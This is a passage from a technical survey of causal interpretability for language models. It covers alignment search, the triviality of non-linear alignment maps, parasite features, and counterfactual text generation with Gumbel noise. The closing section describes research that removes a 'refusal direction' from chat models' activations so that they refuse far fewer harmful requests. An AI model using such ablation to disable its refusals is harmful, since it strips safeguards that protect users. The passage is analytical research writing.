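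$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)} \cdot \frac{p'(y_s)}{p'(y_b)}\right),$$

where $y_b$ and $y_s$ are the correct continuations of base and source, and $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities before and after the edit. If the odds of "is" against "are" go from 9 to 1 to 1 to 9, the effect is $\log 81$, or about 4.4.

Distributed alignment search trains on the model's output, so it may find directions that can produce any output one asks for. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated each experiment with meaningless labels. The model had to answer "dog" for one class of sentences and "give" for the other. They subtracted this effect from the original one and called the result selectivity. (Canby and colleagues use the word differently, for how well an edit preserves a second property.) These are the averages for the largest model:

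| Method for finding the direction | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Clustering into two groups | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Direction of greatest variance | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Distributed alignment search has by far the largest effect, but its value is about three quarters lower in the second column, where the probe scores higher. It also found effects in an untrained Pythia model, which is consistent with Tanyel and Ayvaz's later findings about directions trained to have a large effect.

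Probes do surprisingly well here, even though their accuracy is a poor predictor of what information a network uses. Both can be true because a probe can detect information the network doesn't use, but when the network does use it, the probe's direction is often a reasonable one to edit.

Linear discriminant analysis does barely better than chance, although it is a standard way to separate two classes. Its direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the difference between the class means, $\delta$, adjusted for the covariances, $\Sigma$. The one-dimensional swap probably does poorly with this direction because it both measures and moves the vector along it, whereas LEACE measures along it but moves the vector along $\delta$.

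### What erasure, swaps and steering can establish

Each kind of surgery corresponds to a simpler causal model, though these models vary in detail. For erasure, Geiger and colleagues use three variables: the input, the output, and a switch $Z$ that is 1 if the concept has been erased and 0 otherwise. When $Z$ is 0, the output is the network's normal output, and when $Z$ is 1, it is a degraded behaviour that the researcher specifies, such as choosing the wrong verb form. The experiment succeeds if the network shows this degraded behaviour after erasure and otherwise behaves as before.

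This model distinguishes "gender erased" from "gender not erased", but it has no variable for gender itself, with values such as "male" and "female". Erasure can therefore show that a network uses a concept, but not how. For example, erasing the price from Alpaca's vectors should make its answers worse under all four of the algorithms above, since each of them needs the price. Only the swaps gave different results for different algorithms.

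Mediation analysis corresponds to a simpler model in which the input affects a mediator, which in turn affects the output. A vector mediates the whole effect if this model works without a direct arrow from input to output. The mediator's values are the network's own vectors, so the analysis shows where the effect is carried but not what the vectors represent. To claim that the mediator encodes gender, one has to group its values into "male" and "female" and test whether the condition still holds.

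Swaps between ordinary inputs can test a stated algorithm because the algorithm specifies an output for each combination of base and source inputs. The less detailed the algorithm, the less demanding the test. If the algorithm's only variable is "gender", and its only rule is that "female" leads to "she" and "male" to "he", the swap only has to change the pronoun. Very different computations inside the network could produce this result.

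A successful swap gives some control over the network's behaviour, but steering can also give control where a swap would fail. In the three-neuron network of Makelov and colleagues, adding 2 to the dormant neuron raises the output by 4. Swapping the neuron's value between two inputs changes nothing, because the value is 0 for both. Steering can still be described as causal abstraction, using a simpler model in which the output depends on the steering strength. That model may predict the effect of steering perfectly, even though the neuron plays no part in how the network computes its answers.

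## How much freedom the mapping from network to algorithm may have

Every test of causal abstraction depends on an alignment map from the network to the algorithm. In the experiments so far, this map selected groups of neurons, either directly or after rotating a vector. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require maps this simple. But if the map can be arbitrarily complex, it can compute the algorithm itself, and a perfect score is then very little evidence about how the network works.

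### A stone that runs a program

Philosophers faced this problem long before it arose for language models. On early accounts of computation, a physical system carries out a program if some mapping turns its successive states into the program's successive states (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). For example, suppose a program switches a light on, off, on and off again, and a stone warms in the sun from 10.0 to 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3 degrees. If we map 10.0 and 10.2 to "on" and the other two temperatures to "off", the stone runs the program on these accounts. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 made the best-known arguments of this kind. If they are right, almost everything carries out a computation.

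David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the mapping has to respect causal structure. A program for a light also specifies what would happen in situations that never arose, such as someone pressing a switch. Chalmers therefore divided the computational state into components and required each to correspond to its own part of the physical system, with causal relations among the parts that mirror the program's rules. The stone doesn't meet this requirement because no part of it would act as the switch.

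Interchange interventions impose much the same requirement on a network, because they combine values that no single input produces. One might therefore expect them to rule out trivial mappings.

### Why every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that they don't. In their setting, the alignment map $\phi$ can be any invertible function of a layer's vector. An edit applies $\phi$ to the base and source vectors, swaps some coordinates and applies the inverse:

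$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_b),\, \phi(h_s))\big).$$

The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Different inputs give different vectors at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some vector that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
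- The network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the same task is then a causal abstraction of the network, with perfect accuracy on swaps between inputs.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. In the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers, with 1, 3, 5 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, suppose $\phi$ turns the base's vector into the code (0.1, 0.1) and the source's into (0.2, 0.2), so that either coordinate alone identifies the input. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (0.2, 0.1), which is not the code of any input. The inverse $\phi^{-1}$ has to turn this code into some vector, and we are free to choose which. We choose one from which the network outputs the algorithm's answer after the swap, which is 14 if the algorithm adds the first two numbers first, as before, or $1 + 11 = 12$ if it adds the last two first.

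The mixed codes are countable, but uncountably many vectors lead to each answer, because a small enough change to a vector doesn't change the answer. We can therefore give each mixed code its own vector, which keeps $\phi$ invertible. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

Only runs without a swap test the network's own behaviour. In those runs $\phi^{-1}$ must return the original vector, so the network and the algorithm have to agree on ordinary inputs. Everything the algorithm implies about swaps comes from the map. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that this triviality argument is stronger than the one about the stone, because the map also gives the right results in cases that never occur naturally.

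The assumptions are mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different vectors, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in principle, because the last layer may be too narrow to make every word in a large vocabulary the most probable one, but in practice models seem able to produce nearly all of them. More importantly, the theorem proves only that a map exists. Building it takes complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, and someone who learns a map from examples might never find it.

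### Perfect scores from untrained networks

To test whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues used distributed alignment search but replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can be run backwards exactly. They made the map more complex by adding layers or widening them, and measured accuracy on swaps not used in training.

The first experiment used hierarchical equality, the task with two pairs of objects. The network had three layers of 16 neurons, and the researchers trained each map on 1,280,000 swaps and tested it on 10,000. With rotations, the two equality variables were hard to find in the third layer, as in earlier work. With a ten-layer reversible map, accuracy was close to 100% in all three layers. The earlier finding about where these variables are separate therefore holds for rotations but not for maps in general. In untrained networks with random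 weights, the most complex maps still reached over 80%. Simpler maps did worse at first and improved as the network was trained.

The second task was to name the person who receives something. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, for whether the giver is the person named first. It outputs the second name if so and the first name otherwise. Sutter and colleagues tested it on four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a million training swaps that each replaced half the coordinates at a middle layer. Only the two larger models ever learn the task, yet models of all four sizes reached 100% on the swap test with random weights.

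They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to solve the task at about step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every step, including step 0. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only once training was complete, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's.

The theorem doesn't cover these random models, since they don't solve the task. They can still score perfectly because interchange-intervention accuracy counts only runs with a swap, and in those runs the map helps choose the vector from which the model continues.

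Learning did fail for one algorithm, which also solves hierarchical equality but has the first object itself as its only intermediate variable. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect one exists. A reversible map could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but with 1,280,000 swaps it did not get above 55% even on the training data. Geiger, Harding and Icard take this as a sign of how complex the maps in the theorem must be. That seems right for this algorithm, but the maps for the other algorithms were easy enough to learn.

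### Several explanations of one small network

Freedom can also come from sources other than complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough that they could try almost every explanation of it.

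They first found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still give every answer correctly when the rest is removed. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", and kept every interpretation that was consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for groups of neurons whose activations, when swapped between inputs, changed the output as the algorithm predicted. One can compute "exclusive or" as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and 56 formulas of limited depth give the same result. They tested two algorithms and found 159 alignments with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

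Some of these explanations may be compatible. A network can encode the same variable in two places, and then both alignments are correct, although Méloux and colleagues count them as competing explanations. Two different algorithms are harder to accept as *the* way the network computes its answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where the network represents each variable. Requiring a separate block of neurons for each variable adds a claim about location, but the alignments Méloux and colleagues found already meet this requirement and are still not unique.

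Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of all the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of perfect alignments, up to about four gates. Language models learn many tasks at once, which may reduce the number for them too, but they are also vastly larger, and nobody can enumerate their alignments to check.

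### Linear maps and parasite features

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, usually rotations. This rules out the lookup table, because a linear map cannot assign a separate vector to every pair of inputs. It also makes it possible to distinguish some algorithms. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to compute "($p$ and $q$) or ($q$ and $r$)", which is equivalent to "$q$ and ($p$ or $r$)". In the network's later layers, rotations aligned the second formula better than the first, for which accuracy approached 50%.

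But linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly writes "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". If we add a neuron that is −1 for men and 1 for women but connects to nothing later, the model's behaviour cannot change, and gender still has no influence on the verb.

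Now suppose the model writes "are" when its number coordinate is positive, and both sentences have a number coordinate of −0.5. With the gender neuron first, the man's vector is $(-1, -0.5)$ and the woman's is $(1, -0.5)$. We swap along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, with the man as base and the woman as source:

$$(-1, -0.5) + \tfrac{2}{\sqrt2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(1, 1) = (0, 0.5).$$

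The model writes "are", as if a woman took a plural verb. The first coordinate responds to the difference in gender, and the swap carries that difference to the second coordinate, which controls the verb. In the three-neuron network of Makelov and colleagues, a disconnected neuron similarly changed the value of a dormant one. Here, however, the model uses the second coordinate all the time, for a different concept.

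Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another direction controls the output, and the groups are tight enough relative to the distance that must be covered along the output direction. The two directions may be unrelated. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

The experiments used a map only slightly freer than a rotation, which could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates. With Pythia-1B, this map let the subject's gender control the number of the verb, which is not how English works. The second case tested a serious proposal from a benchmark for interpretability methods, that Llama 3.1 8B might have a variable for the carry in addition. For example, adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. If we swap in the variable's value from $18 +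 11$, where there is nothing to carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the swap worked well with the slightly freer map.

That could mean the model has a carry variable that rotations miss, so the researchers looked further. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by 10. In genuine number agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that lead to singular and plural verbs. The researchers then deleted both of the map's dimensions from the vector. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. Self-repair may have hidden some of the damage, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge, but the model does not seem to need these dimensions to add.

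Plain rotations did worse than the freer map on both tasks. In practice they seem to give better protection, although the theorem for rotations shows that their protection isn't complete.

### Penalties, new inputs and random networks

Another option is to allow any map but penalise complexity. The training results give this some support, since simpler and simpler maps could align the 410-million-parameter model as training progressed. But it is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful enough classifier can learn the task by itself, and they proposed several measures without settling on one. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set the balance for alignment maps either. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation even in their small networks, and they doubt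 that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an algorithm.

A more specific limit is to stop the map from amplifying. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses such a bound in its definition of a representation, which allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. This bound could exclude parasite features that need strong stretching, but it would not exclude rotations, which leave lengths unchanged.

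Testing on unseen inputs is more demanding if they differ from the training inputs in a way that matters. The experiments with Juana and Kristi used new test sentences but repeated names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, the reversible map was still perfect and the rotation did fairly well. The random model's 100% apparently depended on familiar names. This test separates a trained model from an untrained one, but it used only one algorithm, so it doesn't show that a complex map would fail for a wrong algorithm in the trained model. The parasite features also worked on sentences and sums outside the training data.

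Random networks can also serve as a baseline. If a method scores 100% on a model that has learned nothing, then 100% on the trained model is no evidence for the algorithm. By this standard, the reversible maps in the main experiment with names provided no evidence. The two smallest Pythia models even scored lower after training than before. But a low score on a random network does not show that a method is sound. A parasite feature uses a direction that controls the output, such as the one for verb number, and a model acquires that direction through training, so a test on a random network is likely to miss the problem.

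### Carrying out an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but don't conclude that causal abstraction is trivial. On their account, a network carries out an algorithm *relative to a class of translations*. A translation redescribes the network in new variables without losing information, and one then groups and simplifies these variables in the usual way. Few algorithms fit if only rotations count as translations, but every algorithm for the task fits if all invertible functions count.

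They illustrate the difference with hierarchical equality. Imagine a system with two internal variables. $D_1$ is true if the first pair matches, and $D_2$ is the final answer, computed directly from all four objects. No variable stands for "the second pair matches". But the second pair matches exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal, so we can translate $D_2$ into a new variable

$$B_2 = (D_1 = D_2),$$

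and the system then carries out the standard algorithm, which compares each pair and then compares the results. The price is that simple interventions become complicated ones. To set "the first pair matches" to true without disturbing $B_2$, we have to fix $D_1$ and also give $D_2$ a new equation that depends only on the second pair.

Many people would deny that this system really compares the second pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that it does carry out the algorithm, since anyone who has the translation can change one variable, leave the others alone and predict the result. They think the intuition against this concerns what makes a good explanation. We usually want an explanation to cover cases we haven't tested. If we use the standard algorithm to explain how a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, we expect the child to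 manage with arrows in place of faces. A network that compares prices in Canadian dollars should likewise manage in Turkish lira. An algorithm supports such predictions if its variables correspond to parts that the network uses to process new inputs, and a lookup table gives no reason to expect this.

The right restriction on the mapping depends on what someone wants to predict, and it may differ between brains and artificial networks or from task to task. Predictive success is a better argument for linear maps than their simplicity. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models behave on unfamiliar versions of a task.

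Sutter, Yao and colleagues take the stricter position that a feature combining two causally unrelated directions misdescribes the network, however well the swaps work. The carry variable is a test case for both views. Its swaps worked on new sums, so it generalised by that measure. But if the variable explained Llama's addition, deleting it should also have spoiled the sums that need a carry, and it did not. Prediction therefore works as a standard only if researchers vary the kind of edit as well as the inputs.

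### Whether linearity is a finding or a convention

Studies provide real evidence that many variables are encoded linearly, but most of them assumed linearity, so they could not have found a variable encoded in any other way.

Some networks encode information non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe how the direction of a vector in these networks stores the symbol and its length stores the position. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie on the same line, so no rotation can separate them. Another study found a non-linear encoding of the board in a model trained on the game Othello, though later work casts doubt on this.

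The examples from large language models are less clear. In these models, the representations of the days of the week lie on a circle, and those of numbers on a helix. Sutter and colleagues count these among the strong evidence against linear encoding. But a circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane so that a swap replaces both coordinates. Such cases show that a concept need not have a single direction, but they don't rule out linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has a non-linear encoding.

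Sutter and colleagues lean towards linearity in the task with two names, because the accuracy of rotations rose with the model's ability while the eight-layer map scored well throughout. However, they cannot justify this intuition formally, and rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself. Linearity is a well-supported working assumption for a variable such as grammatical number in a language model, but applying it to all variables is still a convention.

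## Interventions are not yet counterfactuals

Suppose an edit works exactly as intended and changes only the encoding of gender. We apply it to a language model, give the model the opening words of a biography, and it writes about a woman. This text doesn't show how the unedited model's original biography would have read under the edit, because a language model normally picks each word at random, using the probabilities it has computed. Even the unedited model might have written something different the second time, so the differences between the two texts come partly from the edit and partly from chance.

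*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that says its favourite colour is blue, like the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue, it may thank the user for asking. But it may do that even if we leave "blue" in place, so the new text doesn't tell us what the model would have said next if it had picked purple.

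An intervention shows how a model behaves after an edit, such as writing "he" 55% of the time instead of 73%. A counterfactual is how one text the model has already written would have read under that edit, with the chance factors behind the text kept the same.

### Holding chance fixed

To do this, one has to separate chance from the rest of the computation. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (later retitled *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*), describe the choice of the next word as

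$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\; \big[(Eh + b)_w + U_t(w)\big].$$

The first term is the word's score, or logit, which the model computes from the text so far. The second is random noise, drawn separately for each word at each position from the Gumbel distribution, where a value is at most $x$ with probability $e^{-e^{-x}}$. The model picks the word with the largest sum. With Gumbel noise, it picks each word with exactly its softmax probability, so its behaviour is unchanged. But once we know the noise, the choice is no longer random, and we can ask what an edited model would have written with the same noise.

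Suppose the vocabulary has two words, "he" and "she". The original model gives them the logits 1 and 0, and the edited model gives them 0.6 and 0.4.

| Noise for "he", "she" | Sums before the edit | Word | Sums after the edit | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.5 | he | 0.4, 0.9 | she |
| 1, 0 | 2, 0 | he | 1.6, 0.4 | he |

Both runs produced "he" before the edit, by a narrow margin in the first and a wide margin in the second. The edit changed the output only in the first run.

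Usually nobody has stored the noise. If all we know is that the model wrote "he", we can infer only that the noise for "she" exceeded the noise for "he" by less than 1. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues therefore sample noise that fits the observed text:

1. Run the original model on the text to get the logits at every position.
2. For the word that won at a position, draw its sum from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_w e^{\text{logit}(w)}$.
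3. For every other word, draw its sum from a Gumbel distribution shifted by its own logit, accepting only values below the winner's sum.
4. Subtract the logits to get the noise.
5. Run the edited model from the same prompt with this noise.

Many noise values fit the same text, so repeating the procedure can give different counterfactuals. In the two-word example, a sentence with "he" keeps it 75% of the time and switches to "she" 25%. With fresh noise, the edited model would write "she" 45% of the time.

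The first version of the paper gave a different rule for the second step, which the final version corrects. The old rule drew the winner's noise from the ordinary Gumbel distribution, ignoring that the word had won. But an improbable word needs unusually large noise to win. When a word with a probability of 1% wins, its noise is on average about 4.6 higher than under the old rule. In the two-word example, the old rule turns "he" into "she" 31% of the time instead of 25%, so it makes edits look somewhat more disruptive than they are.

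Chatzi and colleagues avoid the inference by saving the state of the random number generator at every token. Reusing only the initial seed isn't enough, because the new run starts at a different point in the text and would use the random numbers at the wrong positions. They edit words instead of vectors. In one example, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds the Golden Isle and loses everything. When they renamed her Maeve and continued with fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the old noise, she still "sailed the seven seas" in search of the same island, but was reunited with a lost love at the end. The new name must have caused the different ending, since the noise was the same.

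On average, the share of biographies that use "he" after an edit is the same whether we reuse the original noise or draw fresh noise, so interventions are enough for experiments that measure only such averages. Reusing the noise matters for claims about individual texts, such as how many of them an edit changed.

### What edits do to unrelated sentences

If an edit is surgical, it should leave a sentence on another subject as it was. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and Llama 3 8B, from 2024. They used three kinds of edit:

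- MEMIT, a weight-editing method from the researchers behind ROME, moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome in one copy of GPT-2 XL and koalas from Australia to New Zealand in another.
- Steering shifted the vectors of Llama 3 towards honesty, or shifted those of either model from male to female with MiMiC.
- Instruction tuning retrained all of Llama 3 to follow instructions. This isn't surgery, but it gives a useful comparison.

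For each edit, the original model continued the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens. The researchers generated a counterfactual for each resulting sentence and measured how much of the two openings matched. They also used a separate network to encode both sentences as vectors and compared their meanings on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

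| Edit | Typical shared opening | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Louvre | about 50% | 0.986 |
| MEMIT, koalas | about 50% | 0.976 |
| Steering, gender or honesty | about 30% | 0.863 to 0.873 |
| Instruction tuning | about 24% | 0.870 |

Every edit also changed unrelated text. In one case, GPT-2 XL originally wrote that a moth was native to Mexico and Central America, but after the koala edit it wrote that the moth was native to Switzerland and Italy. The steering edits change only a single layer or a few attention modules, but by these measures they changed unrelated text almost as much as retraining the whole network did.

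The table probably makes the edits look worse than they are, partly because it comes from the first version of the paper, which used the old rule for inferring noise. The length of the shared opening is also a harsh measure, because one changed word alters the context for all later ones. If an edit changed each token with a probability of 6%, about half the continuations would diverge by the twelfth token. Many of the prompts also have a wide range of valid continuations, such as different album titles after "It was also included on". The results show that the edits have side effects, but not that the new sentences are worse.

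The researchers also looked at sentences that an edit should change. They had GPT-2 XL write 75 sentences that mention both the Louvre and Paris, then generated their counterfactuals under the Louvre edit. In the final version of the paper, 54.6% of the counterfactuals place the museum in Rome (60.0% in the first version). This seems low for an edit meant to do that, especially since models edited with ROME almost always gave the new answer to direct questions.

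However, two features of the test make the edit less likely to change the output. A sentence containing "Paris" is evidence that the noise favoured "Paris", and the counterfactual keeps that noise. The edited model would presumably produce "Rome" more often with fresh noise. Some prompts also name the old city, as in "Paris is home to museums such as", and a model can hardly complete that sentence in a way that places the Louvre in Rome.

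The other changes to these sentences are harder to justify. The typical sentence matched its original for only the first 23% of its length, compared with about 50% for the unrelated sentences. In one original sentence, the Louvre had been on the same spot since 1793. In its counterfactual, which mentions neither Paris nor Rome, the museum has been open for more than 2,000 years. The model may associate Rome with antiquity, in which case the new date would follow from the new location and not be a separate error.

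Gender steering has the same difficulty. Llama 3 continued 500 biographies of men, and MiMiC then shifted the model's vectors from male to female. Of the resulting counterfactuals, 52.2% used only female pronouns, 23.2% kept male ones, 16.6% mixed the two and 7.6% had none. Some also changed the person's profession. One assistant professor had taught marketing and management, but his female counterpart taught child development.

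Snæbjarnarson and colleagues offer two explanations. The edit may carry stereotypes, because they fitted it to biographies in which men and women have different jobs. Or the edit may change only the pronoun, and the model's own stereotypes then lead it to change other details. The second explanation cannot cover every case, because in one example a geneticist at a medical centre became a researcher at a school of education, and the new school appears before the word "she".

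One could separate the two explanations by forcing the original pronoun back into the edited run and checking whether the profession still changes. Chatzi and colleagues did something similar with invented census records, again by editing words. Llama 3 generated records that included each person's sex, occupation and income. The researchers changed the sex and regenerated the income, once with the attributes between sex and income held fixed (the direct effect) and once with those attributes regenerated too (the total effect). In both cases, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. The original men and women had identical median incomes, so the original records did not show the bias.

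### Models that agree on everything except the counterfactual

All of these counterfactuals depend on Gumbel noise, and the model's behaviour doesn't tell us that this is the right noise. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, introduced the construction for medical decisions, where one might ask whether a patient who died would have lived under another treatment. They show the problem with four possible outcomes, whose probabilities change under a different treatment:

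| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual treatment | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Other treatment | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

One way to produce such outcomes is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draw a random point, and choose the outcome whose interval contains it. If the actual outcome was 2, the point lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other treatment, outcome 2 covers 0 to 0.25 and outcome 3 covers 0.25 to 0.5, so the counterfactual outcome is 3. But if we order the outcomes 1, 2, 4, 3, the point falls in the interval for outcome 4 instead. Both orderings give the probabilities in the table under both treatments, so no trial could distinguish them.

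The first answer also seems wrong. The other treatment makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before, so it would be odd for that treatment to turn a 2 into a 3. Oberst and Sontag rule this out with a condition called counterfactual stability, which lets the outcome switch from $i$ to $j$ only if the probability of $j$ has grown by a larger factor than that of $i$. Gumbel noise meets this condition. In the example, it leaves outcome 2 in place about 77% of the time and otherwise switches it to 4.

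With only two words, stability determines the answer. The edit above lowers the probability of "he" from 73% to 55%. From these probabilities alone, anywhere from 25% to 62% of the sentences with "he" could have had "she" under the edit. At the upper end, the edit would also turn every "she" into "he". Stability rules out any switch from "she" to "he", so the figure is 25%. With more than two words, several mechanisms are stable and can give different answers.

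Snæbjarnarson and colleagues support their choice of Gumbel noise with a theorem from the psychology of choice. The theorem applies when independent noise from the same distribution is added to each word's logit and the word with the largest total is chosen. With more than two words, only Gumbel noise then gives softmax probabilities. This removes the arbitrary order of the words, but it doesn't show that language models choose words by adding independent noise. The draw from a line gives the same probabilities without adding noise to the logits. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms are possible.

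There are several alternatives:

- Lorberbom and Maddison (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, define a larger family of mechanisms and train one to make estimates of counterfactual effects vary as little as possible. This makes the estimates more precise, but precision is no evidence that the mechanism is the true one.
- Chatzi and colleagues also tried the draw from a line. Its counterfactuals were closer to the original texts than new text with fresh noise, but less close than those from Gumbel noise.
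- One can report the whole range of possible answers, such as the 25% to 62% above. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) traces this approach to work by Balke and Pearl in 1997, and warns that Gumbel noise may be unsuitable where a problem calls for different assumptions.

Stability is not always desirable either. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that counterfactuals with Gumbel noise always raise the probability of the observed token. This is reasonable when an edit should leave most of the sentence unchanged, but there is less reason to favour the token sampled in English when the edit changes the language to French.

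The choice of mechanism also affects the figures for side effects. In the example with four outcomes, Gumbel noise leaves the outcome unchanged in about 60% of cases, but another mechanism with the same probabilities could leave it unchanged in 70%, which is the maximum because the two rows of the table overlap by only 0.70. Some of the changes to the Wikipedia sentences may therefore come from the assumption about noise. They can't all come from it, since an edit that didn't alter the probabilities would leave every sentence unchanged.

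### What a rerun can settle

In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic about claims of what a model would have done on the same prompt under an unobserved intervention. They call such claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". In one of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have output if its layer-5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's recipe for counterfactuals has three steps: infer the unobserved factors from what happened, make the change, and compute the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second step, because it lacks the causal model needed for the other two.

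For a single forward pass, this seems mistaken. The network is a causal model without noise terms, so once we know the prompt, there are no unobserved factors to infer. If we run the remaining layers on the Colosseum activations and repeat the arithmetic exactly, the new probabilities are the counterfactual ones, and anyone with the weights can check them.

Joshi and colleagues themselves list as an open question when patching gives the true counterfactual. The answer depends on what the counterfactual is about.

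| What would have happened to | Does a rerun settle it? |
|---|---|
| The next-word probabilities, with this vector replaced | Yes |
| The text, if the model always takes the most probable word | Yes |
| A randomly sampled text, if the software saved its random state | Yes, for that sampling program |
| A randomly sampled text, if the random state is lost | No, it gives probabilities, and only under an assumed mechanism |
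| The text, had the model represented the person as a woman | Only if the edit changes the encoding of gender and nothing else |
| The text, had the person been a woman | No |

The third row requires no assumption about Gumbel noise, because the sampling program is an actual mechanism that someone can read and rerun. But the answer depends on the program. Two programs that sample by picking a random point on a line divided among the words could give different counterfactuals for the same language model if they put the words in different orders.

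The fourth row matters most when someone wants to explain a particular failure. In another of Joshi and colleagues' examples, a model complied with a harmful request, and the question is which change to its activations would have made it refuse. Suppose the model refuses this prompt 20% of the time, and 60% of the time after an edit. Enough reruns will establish both rates, but the rates don't determine whether the edit would have prevented the harmful answer someone actually received. They imply only that it would have prevented between 50% and 75% of such answers. More reruns with fresh noise won't narrow this range, so the pessimism is justified here.

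Joshi and colleagues also point out that a counterfactual has to specify what stays fixed. In the self-repair example, setting $x$ to 0 leaves the output at 1 if the backup can respond, but lowers it to 0 if we freeze the backup. The question "Would the output have changed without $x$?" is therefore ambiguous, but we can verify the answer to either version with a rerun.

The last two rows are about concepts, and for these the network's equations are not enough. To find out what the model would have written had it represented the person as a woman, we have to decide which change to the vector amounts to that, and rerunning the model doesn't test that choice. Similarly, a rerun after the Louvre edit shows what GPT-2 XL would have written with the edited weights, but not what it would have written had it learned in training that the Louvre is in Rome.

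Nor can a rerun show what Barry Wax's biographer would have written about a woman, since the network's equations start from the finished text.

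## What causal words claim and what the experiments support

Researchers are more likely to write that a layer "encodes" a concept or that a direction "controls" a behaviour than that they replaced a vector and the output changed. Claims that use these words require different amounts of evidence. Refusal, in which a chat model declines a request, illustrates the difference.

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed a vector $r$, the difference between a model's mean representations of harmful and harmless instructions. They projected this direction out at every layer and token position. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests now refused far fewer. Adding $r$ made the models refuse harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues call the direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

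### Refusal in five words

In its weakest sense, "encodes" means only that a classifier can predict the concept from the vectors. Joshi and colleagues, using refusal as their example, accept such a result as evidence that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not as evidence that the layer computes it.

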